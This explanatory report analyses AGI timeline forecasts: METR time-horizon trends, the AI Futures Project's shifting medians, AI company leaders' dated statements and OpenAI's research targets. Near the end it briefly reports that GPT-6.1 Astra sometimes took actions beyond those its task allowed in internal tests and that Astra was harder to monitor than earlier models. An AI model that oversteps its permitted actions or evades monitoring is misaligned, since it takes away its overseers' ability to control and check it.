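Suppose AGI needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. From 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would have to grow 125-fold, which is about seven doublings.

| Doubling time | Waiting time | Date |
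|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's trend since 2024) | 20 months | November 2027 |
| 4 months (a slower recent estimate) | 28 months | July 2028 |
| 7 months (the trend from 2019 to 2025) | 49 months | April 2030 |

The table's dates span nearly two and a half years, although every row has the same start and finish. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast trend will probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers have recently made large gains from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They could expand this training very quickly while it used little of their computing power, but not once it uses a large share. Other forecasters expect growth to speed up because they think AI will do more of the research.

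Kwa and colleagues made a similar calculation in 2025 for a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central date was mid-2029, but they noted that the faster growth of 2024 and 2025, if it continued, would bring the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026. Measured horizons grew faster than their main trend line. From 16 hours, one working month is 3.4 doublings away, so even doubling every seven months would now reach it in early 2028.

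The required horizon is much harder to estimate than the doubling time. If AGI requires a horizon of three years instead of one, reaching it takes another 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month rate. METR's data don't show which requirement is right. METR also measures task length by how long people new to the task take. On a set of real fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A requirement stated in hours of experienced staff time would therefore be roughly two to four doublings further away than the same number of hours on METR's scale.

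### The model behind AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI progresses from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the lead author, and Eli Lifland worked on the forecasts. At the end of 2025, the group published the AI Futures Model, which replaced the scenario's original calculations.

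The model gives dates for several milestones. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. The definition of a superhuman AI researcher is similar but covers the company's entire research staff. Top-expert-dominating AI, which Kokotajlo and Lifland call AGI, at least matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

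Like Cotra, they use effective compute, which grows when developers buy more chips or find better algorithms. The original version of the model used METR's time horizon to set how much effective compute an automated coder needs. A modeller chooses the time horizon such a system would have, then uses the trend in horizons to estimate how much effective compute would produce it.

Automation also speeds up the research itself. AI that writes code faster lets researchers try more ideas, although they still need chips to run the experiments. More capable AI is also better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill the group calls research taste. Good experiments lead to better algorithms, which raise effective compute and produce AI that is better at coding and choosing experiments.

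Progress can slow despite this feedback, because the easiest improvements come first and later ones take more work. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. If doubling the total research done so far more than doubles algorithmic efficiency, each further doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the last, which modellers call a software-only singularity. If it less than doubles efficiency, progress gradually slows. A small change in the assumed returns to research can therefore determine whether superintelligence is forecast to follow an automated coder within months or after many years.

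### How the medians moved

Lifland said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *50*, 2026) that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and by November 2025 it was about 2030. The first results of the AI Futures Model put Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder in late 2029 and Lifland's in early 2032. The dates had moved later partly because AI was improving more slowly than in the scenario, at an estimated 65% or so of its pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). The new model also assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

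The medians then moved earlier. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the automated coder in mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. The group had switched to METR's larger set of tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

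The formula above gives a rough estimate of how much those two choices mattered. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a three-year one takes 8.6 doublings, or 47 months at the old rate and 34 months at Kokotajlo's new one. Cutting the requirement to one year shortens that to 28 months. The total reduction of 19 months is close to the year and a half by which his median moved. But Lifland's median moved by a similar amount with a smaller change in the doubling time and no reported change in the requirement, so the full model depends on more than these two numbers.

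By August, the group wanted an alternative to time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses", including that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They added two measures, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up the companies' software engineers). For uplift, they extrapolate the excess above 1, which is 0.5 for an engineer who works 1.5 times as fast. If an automated coder corresponds to working five times as fast, the excess must reach 4, three doublings away. The new measures moved their dates only slightly earlier.

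The largest change came in November, after METR had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from the use of AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

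Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In the November update, every author now expects one during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI that outperforms top experts arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

They reached the new dates by extending several recent trends. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gave a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research that AI handles gave late 2027, and extrapolating the staff-reported speed-up gave mid-2028. They also reran the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027, but it was later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in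 May.

These methods agree fairly well, but much of their evidence comes from Anthropic, so a mistake in interpreting its data could shift several of the dates in the same direction. The February 2027 result also depends on a model that gave the observation less than a 4% chance, so either something unlikely happened or the model is wrong. Filtering the simulations selects the unusual ones that match the observation but leaves the model's structure unchanged. Lifland and colleagues also looked for errors in the structure, but reached no firm conclusion.

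The newsletter writer thezvi agreed in *Quickly, There's No Time* that dates should move earlier, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He thought many forecasters were catching up with evidence they should have accepted months before, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress.

### Sensitivity to the shape of the curve and the kind of task

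A constant doubling time is an assumption. Someone who can complete a two-year project can probably complete a four-year one, so each doubling might require less new skill than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Seven doublings then take 21 months instead of 28, and an unlimited number take only 40. Starting from March 2026, the horizon would become infinite in July 2029, so by then it would have passed whatever length AGI requires. If each doubling takes 5% less time, that happens in November 2032. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve of this kind, but the two can look alike for years.

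Requiring higher reliability makes the forecast dates later. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so models reach a given horizon two to two and a half doublings later at 80% than at 50%, or eight to ten months later at the four-month doubling rate. The doubling times at the two success rates were almost the same, so the choice of success rate affects the level of the trend line much more than its slope. METR cannot measure a 99% horizon well, because that would take many more short tasks and a few faulty ones would distort the result. The reliability needed depends on the job. A developer looking for a better algorithm can discard nine failed attempts and keep the tenth, but an airline's booking system has to work nearly every time.

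Reanalyses of METR's data mostly support the slope and raise more doubts about the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could move horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. At a four-month doubling time, that would shift a date by about five months. The post adds that the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which nobody outside METR can test yet.

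The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined whether multiplying a task's length by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder, so a model can go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models' horizons passed through that range between early 2023 and early 2025, so some of the growth in those years probably overstates how much the models improved. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises with task length roughly as METR assumes, though the data provide little evidence about tasks that take months.

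The largest uncertainty is whether progress on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work, which rarely comes with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam argues that it carries over poorly. He compares METR's chart with records from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI handles much shorter tasks. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, whereas in March METR had put the best model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more.

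If the horizon on real work is one fifth as long as METR's but grows at the same rate, doubling every four months, the difference adds about nine months to the forecast. Slower growth would matter far more, because the gap would widen with every doubling. Kwa and colleagues tested for slower growth in 2025 by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as quickly. However, even the messiest of those tasks were scored automatically. Four months of records from one company are also not enough to establish a slower trend.

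### Who supplies the measurements

Forecasters have to keep changing the measures they use. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that models score too highly for the test to distinguish between them. Test questions also leak into training data. The AI Futures Project relied on time horizons in April 2026, added coding uplift and revenue in August, and gave the most weight in November to METR's estimate for Anthropic. With each change, forecasters must judge what level of the new measure corresponds to full automation.

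Few groups can check the measurements from scratch. METR's evaluation of one model takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, and collecting new human times would require thousands of hours of professional work. The AI Futures Project has called METR's measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures from METR, and Fithian and ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's results instead of collecting new ones. Reanalysis can catch statistical mistakes, but not a poor choice of tasks or of people to time. METR tried its method on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of software problems, and found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on its own tasks over a similar period. METR thinks part of the difference comes from how SWE-bench's annotators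 estimated task lengths.

Some measurements also depend on the companies whose progress they track. Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, in November 2024, when the best models could solve less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Its contract had prevented it from saying so earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them.

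No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke that agreement. But anyone who moved an AGI date earlier because of the score was relying on OpenAI's own result on a test it had paid for and could largely see. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open with its contributors. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The two results are not directly comparable, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model, probably with more computing power, and an earlier set of problems.

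Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but outsiders cannot measure how much AI speeds up a company's research without the company's data. Anthropic gave METR access to unreleased models' results, training data and staff, but kept the right to redact anything not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it says much of the redacted evidence is open to several interpretations. Other forecasters therefore cannot check the number that the AI Futures Project relied on when it moved its dates into 2027.

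## Dates given by developers: forecasts, targets and promises

The people who run AI companies can see internal data that outside modellers lack, and several have given dates of their own. Most fall between 2026 and 2030, earlier than the medians from surveys and expert panels. These leaders gave their dates in essays, interviews and submissions to governments, where they don't have to specify the event or attach a probability.

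### What company leaders have said

The table covers Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI company DeepMind, as well as a forecast that Anthropic sent to the US government. Some of the quotations come from the speakers' own writing, and journalists reported the rest. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* collected several of the quotations from January 2025. Heath (2026) interviewed Altman for TIME magazine in *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* and had also covered his December 2024 remark for The Verge, a technology news site. Fortune (2025) reported what Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt.

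| Date | Speaker and setting | Event | Hedge | Date implied | Reason given with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | Hassabis | AGI | "as soon as 10 years" | 2034 at the earliest | None in the remark |
| October 2024 | Amodei, essay | Powerful AI | "could come as early as 2026", or take much longer | 2026 at the earliest | He set the question aside |
| December 2024 | Altman, DealBook Summit | AGI | "My guess", and "sooner than most people in the world think" | None | None in the remark |
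| January 2025 | Altman, blog | AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" | "confident we know how to build" it | None | OpenAI knows the method |
| January 2025 | Hassabis, podcast | A system with all human cognitive capabilities | "probably a handful of years away" | About 2028 to 2030 | None in the remark |
| January 2025 | Amodei, Davos | Models that "gradually get better than us at almost everything" | "relatively confident" | 2027 to January 2028 | None in the remark |
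| March 2025 | Anthropic, submission to the US government | Powerful AI | "expect" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Amodei's essay |
| September 2025 | Altman, Die Welt | Models that do things people cannot | "I'd be very surprised" otherwise | By 2030 | Progress since ChatGPT |
| January 2026 | Amodei, essay | Powerful AI | "as soon as" one to two years, in Fortune's summary | 2027 to January 2028 at the earliest | Steady gains from computing power, and AI that writes code |
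| January 2026 | Hassabis, Davos | A system with all human cognitive capabilities | About a 50% chance | By the end of the decade | Coding and mathematics are easier to automate than natural science |
| August 2026 | Altman, TIME | An internal system that OpenAI would call AGI | He "expects" it, in press summaries | End of 2026 | The coming model should invent new things |
| September 2026 | Amodei, essay | AI that builds better AI | "is starting to happen across the industry" | Already under way | A claim about the present |

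Only Hassabis's 2026 statement includes a probability, which puts his median date at about 2030. Readers have to infer the other probabilities from the wording. Amodei's "could come as early as" 2026 suggests a small chance, while Altman's "I'd be very surprised" if it hasn't arrived by 2030 suggests a large one, so the two dates may not conflict.

The dates also refer to different events. Hassabis's is the strictest, because his system must have every cognitive ability that people have. Altman's event for 2030 is so loosely worded that, taken literally, it had already happened by 2025, because programs could by then predict the shapes of proteins far faster than any biologist. He presumably meant something more impressive, but he didn't say how much more.

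Axios complained that "a few years" is a convenient forecast, close enough to excite people but distant enough that most will forget it before the date arrives. Converting each statement into calendar years is one way to check for this. Amodei's dates have not changed, since two or three years from January 2025 and one or two years from January 2026 both give January 2027 to January 2028. Hassabis's date moved substantially within a few months, from 2034 at the earliest to around 2028 to 2030 (in January 2025 he also spoke of "three to five years"), and has changed little since.

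Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the government left out a caveat from an essay it cited. Amodei had written in that essay, five months earlier, that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Anthropic told the government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The company had turned his earliest plausible date into its central expectation, although the essay contains no central estimate.

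Altman has changed both the date and the event he forecasts. In September 2024 he wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was possible in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days would end in March 2030, and four thousand in September 2035. (Fortune (2025) attributed the phrase to his January 2025 blog post.) According to a New York Times report that Axios cites, he told Donald Trump shortly before the inauguration that the industry would deliver AGI during the new presidential term, which ends in January 2029. In January 2025 he also asked fans to lower their expectations after rumours spread that OpenAI had already achieved AGI. By August 2025 he was calling AGI an unhelpful term (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*).

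News outlets sometimes make an old date look new. In June 2026, Fortune again introduced Altman's 2030 remark as possibly his boldest prediction yet, and changed "as soon as 2026" to "as soon as this year" in its paraphrase of what he expected next. The interview was nine months old, and he had not been asked again. A reader who counted the two articles as separate forecasts would wrongly conclude that Altman had kept his date after seeing nine more months of progress.

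### The report of AGI by the end of 2026

On 6 September 2026, the Chinese technology site TMTPost published *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, a headline stating that OpenAI would achieve AGI by the end of the year. The article cited unnamed reports from late August. The remarks it covered come from Heath's interview, which TIME published on 26 August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026) and Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general y por qué Sam Altman asegura* (2026) relayed them on 27 August and named TIME as the source.

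The report is therefore genuine, but the headline overstated what Altman said. He said that OpenAI had not quite reached AGI but that by the end of the year it would have an internal system that deserved the name. eWeek reports that the company would call this system AGI, while Infobae reports that Altman himself would. Either way, OpenAI decides whether the date has been met. It does not have to release the system, so customers and independent testers might be unable to test the claim.

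Altman also played down the term "AGI". A few days before OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, he told the Sources podcast that AGI was "at best" very poorly defined and that he had been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term" (Formosa Deportiva, *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*). On release day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide.

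In little more than a week, OpenAI's two most prominent leaders had said that AGI was four months away, that the word meant very little and that AGI might already exist. These statements can all be sincere, because OpenAI's Charter contains no test for whether AGI has been reached. But they make the end-of-2026 date a weak forecast of any technical event and mostly a forecast of what Altman will be willing to call AGI.

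Altman had changed his mind about that before. In a 2026 Forbes profile he said "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but a few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". He also conceded that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", according to Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. In July he went further, saying that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses people, had arrived, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. He gave his date for an internal AGI a month later.

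His most recent public forecast does not use the word. At an Amazon conference on 1 December, he predicted that progress would speed up again in 2027 and that people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed" by the end of that year, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

### Trends, unreleased models and internal measures

Company leaders rarely show how they arrived at a date. They mention three kinds of evidence: the long trend of improvement from more computing power, models the public has not yet seen, and internal measurements.

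The trend is the easiest to reconstruct. In early 2025, the computing power used to train leading models was growing more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms made each calculation go about three times as far. Together they raised effective compute about twelvefold a year. GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, had roughly 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-2. If another increase of that size would bring a similar jump in ability, the wait after GPT-4 is

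log(300,000) / log(12) ≈ 5.1 years

which gives the spring of 2028. GPT-2 could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, while GPT-4 could outscore most high-school students on college entrance exams, so it is easy to see why someone might expect the next jump to reach AGI.

However, the calculation only estimates when the computing power will be available. Researchers can predict quite accurately how additional training will improve a model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Nobody knows what perplexity corresponds to AGI. OpenAI may soon provide better data, because it has promised to publish its models' progress on perplexity. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI regards perplexity as its closest approximation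 to a model's IQ and wants to use it, along with other tests, to set thresholds at which developers must prove that their safeguards work.

Unreleased models probably explain some of the sudden changes in tone. At the DealBook Summit in early December 2024, Altman guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December, and in January he wrote that the company knew how to build AGI. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach o3 to reason through problems, and the method was improving scores quickly. On a set of science questions written for people with PhDs, GPT-4 had done only slightly better than random guessing in 2023. The first reasoning model, o1, scored about 70% in 2024, and o3 scored higher.

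Outsiders were impressed by o3 but more cautious. In Fortune (2024), François Chollet, who created a well-known test of whether AI can handle unfamiliar puzzles, called the model "a big milestone on the way towards AGI" but noted that it still failed a fair number of simple tasks. The organisation that runs his test described the result as a surprising jump. Unlike Altman, who was looking at much the same scores, Chollet did not conclude that the route to AGI was known.

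Early access to models also puts insiders only months ahead of the public. The public could use o3 about four months after OpenAI announced it. TIME's reporter watched Astra work on a research-level mathematics problem in the summer of 2026, and customers began to get the model in September. If company leaders and outside forecasters differed only in what they had seen, their dates should differ by months. The gap between Amodei's window and the researchers' median of 2042 is about 15 years, so most of it must come from how they interpret the evidence and define the event. Insiders may also know of early experiments that will produce advances years later, which would justify a somewhat larger gap than early access alone. Brockman hinted at this in the spring of 2026, when he said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that OpenAI had "line of sight to much better models coming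 this year", but that covers only about the following eight months.

The internal measures vary greatly in quality. In the TIME interview, OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, estimated that the company had covered about 80% of the distance to AGI. Infobae points out that this is an internal estimate and that no scale exists for measuring it. Even an exact figure would not give a date. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so 80% in ten years and eight months is an average of 7.5 percentage points a year. At that pace, the remaining 20 points would take until the spring of 2029. To finish by the end of 2026, OpenAI would have to move about eight times as fast as its average so far. That may be possible, since progress has sped up and the early years produced little that looked like AGI, but the date would then depend far more on the speed-up than on the 80%.

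Benchmark scores are more precise, though a developer can influence them through the software that surrounds the model. When OpenAI released Astra, it reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of Chollet's test made up of unfamiliar interactive games. TMTPost notes that the score on a neutral setup was 62.7%. The higher score came from a setup that used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between steps. Both results are legitimate, because customers can use such software too, but someone extending the trend in scores would get very different dates depending on which one they used.

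### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic has published a more systematic internal measure, the R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude carries out. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of this work that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic labels this level AL4, and people still supervise the work.

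Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate the work. Models can rate far more work than people could read, and can be given the same instructions each time. But a model may rate Claude too highly, for example by mistaking a confident plan for a good one. If that error stayed constant, the ratings would be too high, but the rise would still be real. If Anthropic switched to a newer model for the later ratings, part of the rise could come from the switch. People outside the company could check the ratings by scoring a random sample of the same work without knowing its date or the model's ratings.

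AI's share of the work also depends on whether it is measured in tasks or hours. Suppose a team completes 100 tasks, of which 26 take an hour each and 74 take ten hours each. If Claude leads all the short ones, it leads 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the hours. AI can also raise its share by doing work that nobody would have bothered to do before, such as testing thirty small variations of an experiment when a researcher would have tried three.

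The index also doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, a project would finish 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be larger if Claude also sped up the work that people lead, and smaller if experiments had to wait for chips. This is one reason forecasters wanted METR's separate estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic.

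The index has only two published points, too few to show what shape its growth will take, so it supports a wide range of dates. If the share keeps rising by about 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 90% in November 2027. But many technologies spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the end. If the simplest such curve, a logistic one, is fitted through 1% in February and 26% in August, it reaches 90% around the end of January 2027, ten months earlier. Both dates could be too early, because the last tenth of the work may include choosing what to research, which could be much harder to automate than running experiments.

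### Four tests for a promise

Developers present forecasts, targets and product plans in much the same language, so it helps to ask four questions: whether the deliverable is specified well enough to tell if it has arrived, whether it has a date, whether anyone is entitled to it, and what happens if the date passes without it. These points are normally all settled in a supply contract, but may all be left open in a research programme. The table applies the questions to a cancelled OpenAI product, OpenAI's two research targets and Anthropic's forecast of March 2025.

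| | GPT-6.1 Astra | Research intern | Automated researcher | Powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliverable | A named model, open to the public | Defined, without a success rate | Defined loosely | Several listed abilities |
| Date | October 2026 | September 2026 | March 2028 | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Who is entitled to it | Nobody, from the plan alone | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| If the date passes | Lost sales | Some embarrassment | Some embarrassment | A wrong forecast |

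### The GPT-6.1 Astra release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the release. In internal tests, the model had sometimes taken actions beyond those its task allowed.

This plan was closer to a product promise than the other three statements because it named a model, an audience and a month. But a product's name guarantees little about what it can do. OpenAI could have trained a more restrained model, called it GPT-6.1 Astra and released it on time. A customer who needed particular abilities would have had to write them into a contract.

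The plan alone gave customers no right to the model, so OpenAI could cancel it without owing them anything, though the cancellation did have a commercial downside. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI wrote in an essay at the end of November that it had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this had put it at a real disadvantage to competitors. A binding delivery date would have added a financial penalty, giving OpenAI a reason to release a model that had failed its tests. It is safer if developers can miss such dates without a large financial penalty.

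Stopping one model may do little to slow a developer's overall research. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. OpenAI reported in September that researchers had moved much of that capacity to other models, offsetting about 85% of the decline. A cancelled product is therefore weak evidence that the company's research targets will slip by the same amount.

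### The research intern and the automated researcher

In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI had internal goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true" automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that "we may totally fail at this goal". These dates are unusually clear examples of targets, because OpenAI would work towards them and report on them publicly but did not claim that it was likely to meet them.

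On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target "according to our measurements". By its definition, the intern does well-defined research under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher days. Altman's original announcement had also said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of chips, which the September 2026 definition does not require.

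The most relevant evidence is how often OpenAI's agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. An AI classifier sorted these tasks by how long they would take a person and judged whether the agents succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

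That figure covers only the successes, so the share of all tasks that agents finished unaided was lower. If agents had succeeded at 60 of every 100 such tasks, they would have finished fewer than 30 without help. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Those might well be the more open-ended ones, which METR and others have found AI does worse on.

The interventions do not contradict OpenAI's claim, because its definition allows for human direction, which human interns also need. But four to eight hours is at most one working day, and the definition includes tasks that take a few days. OpenAI notes that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so the multi-day tasks probably involved even more help. The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on interventions, so a system that completed one three-day task in five, with a researcher correcting it every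 afternoon, could arguably qualify. OpenAI chose the definition, collected the data and announced the result, and an outsider could not have disproved its claim with this evidence.

OpenAI also reports how much its researchers use the agents. By mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by use, used more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. For every eight-hour day a person worked, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 such days. One internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help became much less active. These figures suggest a real change in how people work, since few researchers would keep using agents this heavily if the agents weren't useful, but they don't show that the agents do three quarters of the research. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and OpenAI cautions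 that overall progress will probably not keep pace with these numbers.

The automated researcher is due eighteen months after the intern, and its definition is even looser. It has to advance AI research under supervision, which the intern arguably does already. OpenAI has not said what share of its research the system must do or how much supervision it may have, so the company could declare success in March 2028 with a system whose abilities fall anywhere in a very wide range.

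OpenAI might also miss this date on purpose. It wrote in the same post that it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself, and that it would slow or stop development if it could not make its systems safe enough. In its November essay, OpenAI proposes that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, and that the first test should be whether people can still monitor the models. Axios reported at Astra's release that the model was already harder to monitor than its predecessors in some evaluations. Anyone forecasting the March 2028 date therefore has to estimate both whether OpenAI will be able to build the system by then and whether it will choose to. If the chance that it can is 60%, and the chance that it goes ahead given that it can is 70%, the overall chance is 42%.

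### Anthropic's forecast to the US government

Anthropic made its forecast in response to a request for ideas on the government's AI Action Plan. The company described powerful AI much as Amodei had in his essay, by listing abilities such as matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields. This description is more specific than OpenAI's definition of an automated researcher, but people could still disagree about whether a system met it, because there is no standard test for comparing a system with Nobel Prize winners.

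The main difference from OpenAI's targets is that Anthropic did not say who would build the system. If a competitor built powerful AI in January 2027, the forecast would be correct even if Anthropic's models fell far short. OpenAI, by contrast, would miss its March 2028 engineering target if only a rival had an automated researcher by then. Anthropic's forecast can also fail for reasons outside the company's control, such as an industry-wide chip shortage or a government order to stop training.

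Anthropic wanted the government to act on its forecast, although the forecast was not a promise. The submission called for stronger controls on chip exports, more government testing of AI models and a large expansion of the electricity supply for AI by 2027. These proposals are more urgent if powerful AI is less than two years away. Better testing would also be useful on a longer timeline, but power plants take years to build and operate for decades. If the government built them for a 2027 deadline and powerful AI arrived in 2040, it would have paid for them much too early and could not recover the money from Anthropic.

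## Contracts that tied money to AGI

Developers rarely lose money when a stated AGI date turns out to be wrong. Between 2019 and 2026, however, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft included terms, known as the AGI clause, that would change both companies' rights once OpenAI reached AGI. The clause set no date for AGI, but by 2026 a declaration of AGI could have saved OpenAI billions of dollars a year.

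### A licence that stopped at AGI

In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman wrote in the announcement that selling a product was the more obvious way to raise money but would have changed the company's focus. According to Fortune (2019), he said OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. Fortune also pointed out that some of the money might go back to Microsoft as payments for cloud computing.

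The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a news item, quotes its definition of AGI, which is almost identical to the one in OpenAI's Charter except that it refers to "a highly autonomous system" rather than "systems". A collection of specialised programs might therefore meet the Charter's definition, while the contract arguably required one system that could do most of the work. OpenAI's public announcement instead described AGI as a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert.

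OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, because it could then keep its most valuable technology or sell it to someone else. Each year of delay gave Microsoft more models to sell. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. That was a large concession by Microsoft, but the Reuters commentary *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests it was probably easy to make in 2019. OpenAI's leading language model at the time was GPT-2, whose time horizon METR later put at two seconds.

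### The $100 billion definition

Microsoft eventually invested about $13 billion in OpenAI. In December 2024, The Information reported that an unpublished agreement from 2023 contained a financial test for AGI (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. That maximum, which existed because OpenAI capped its investors' returns at the time, was about $100 billion.

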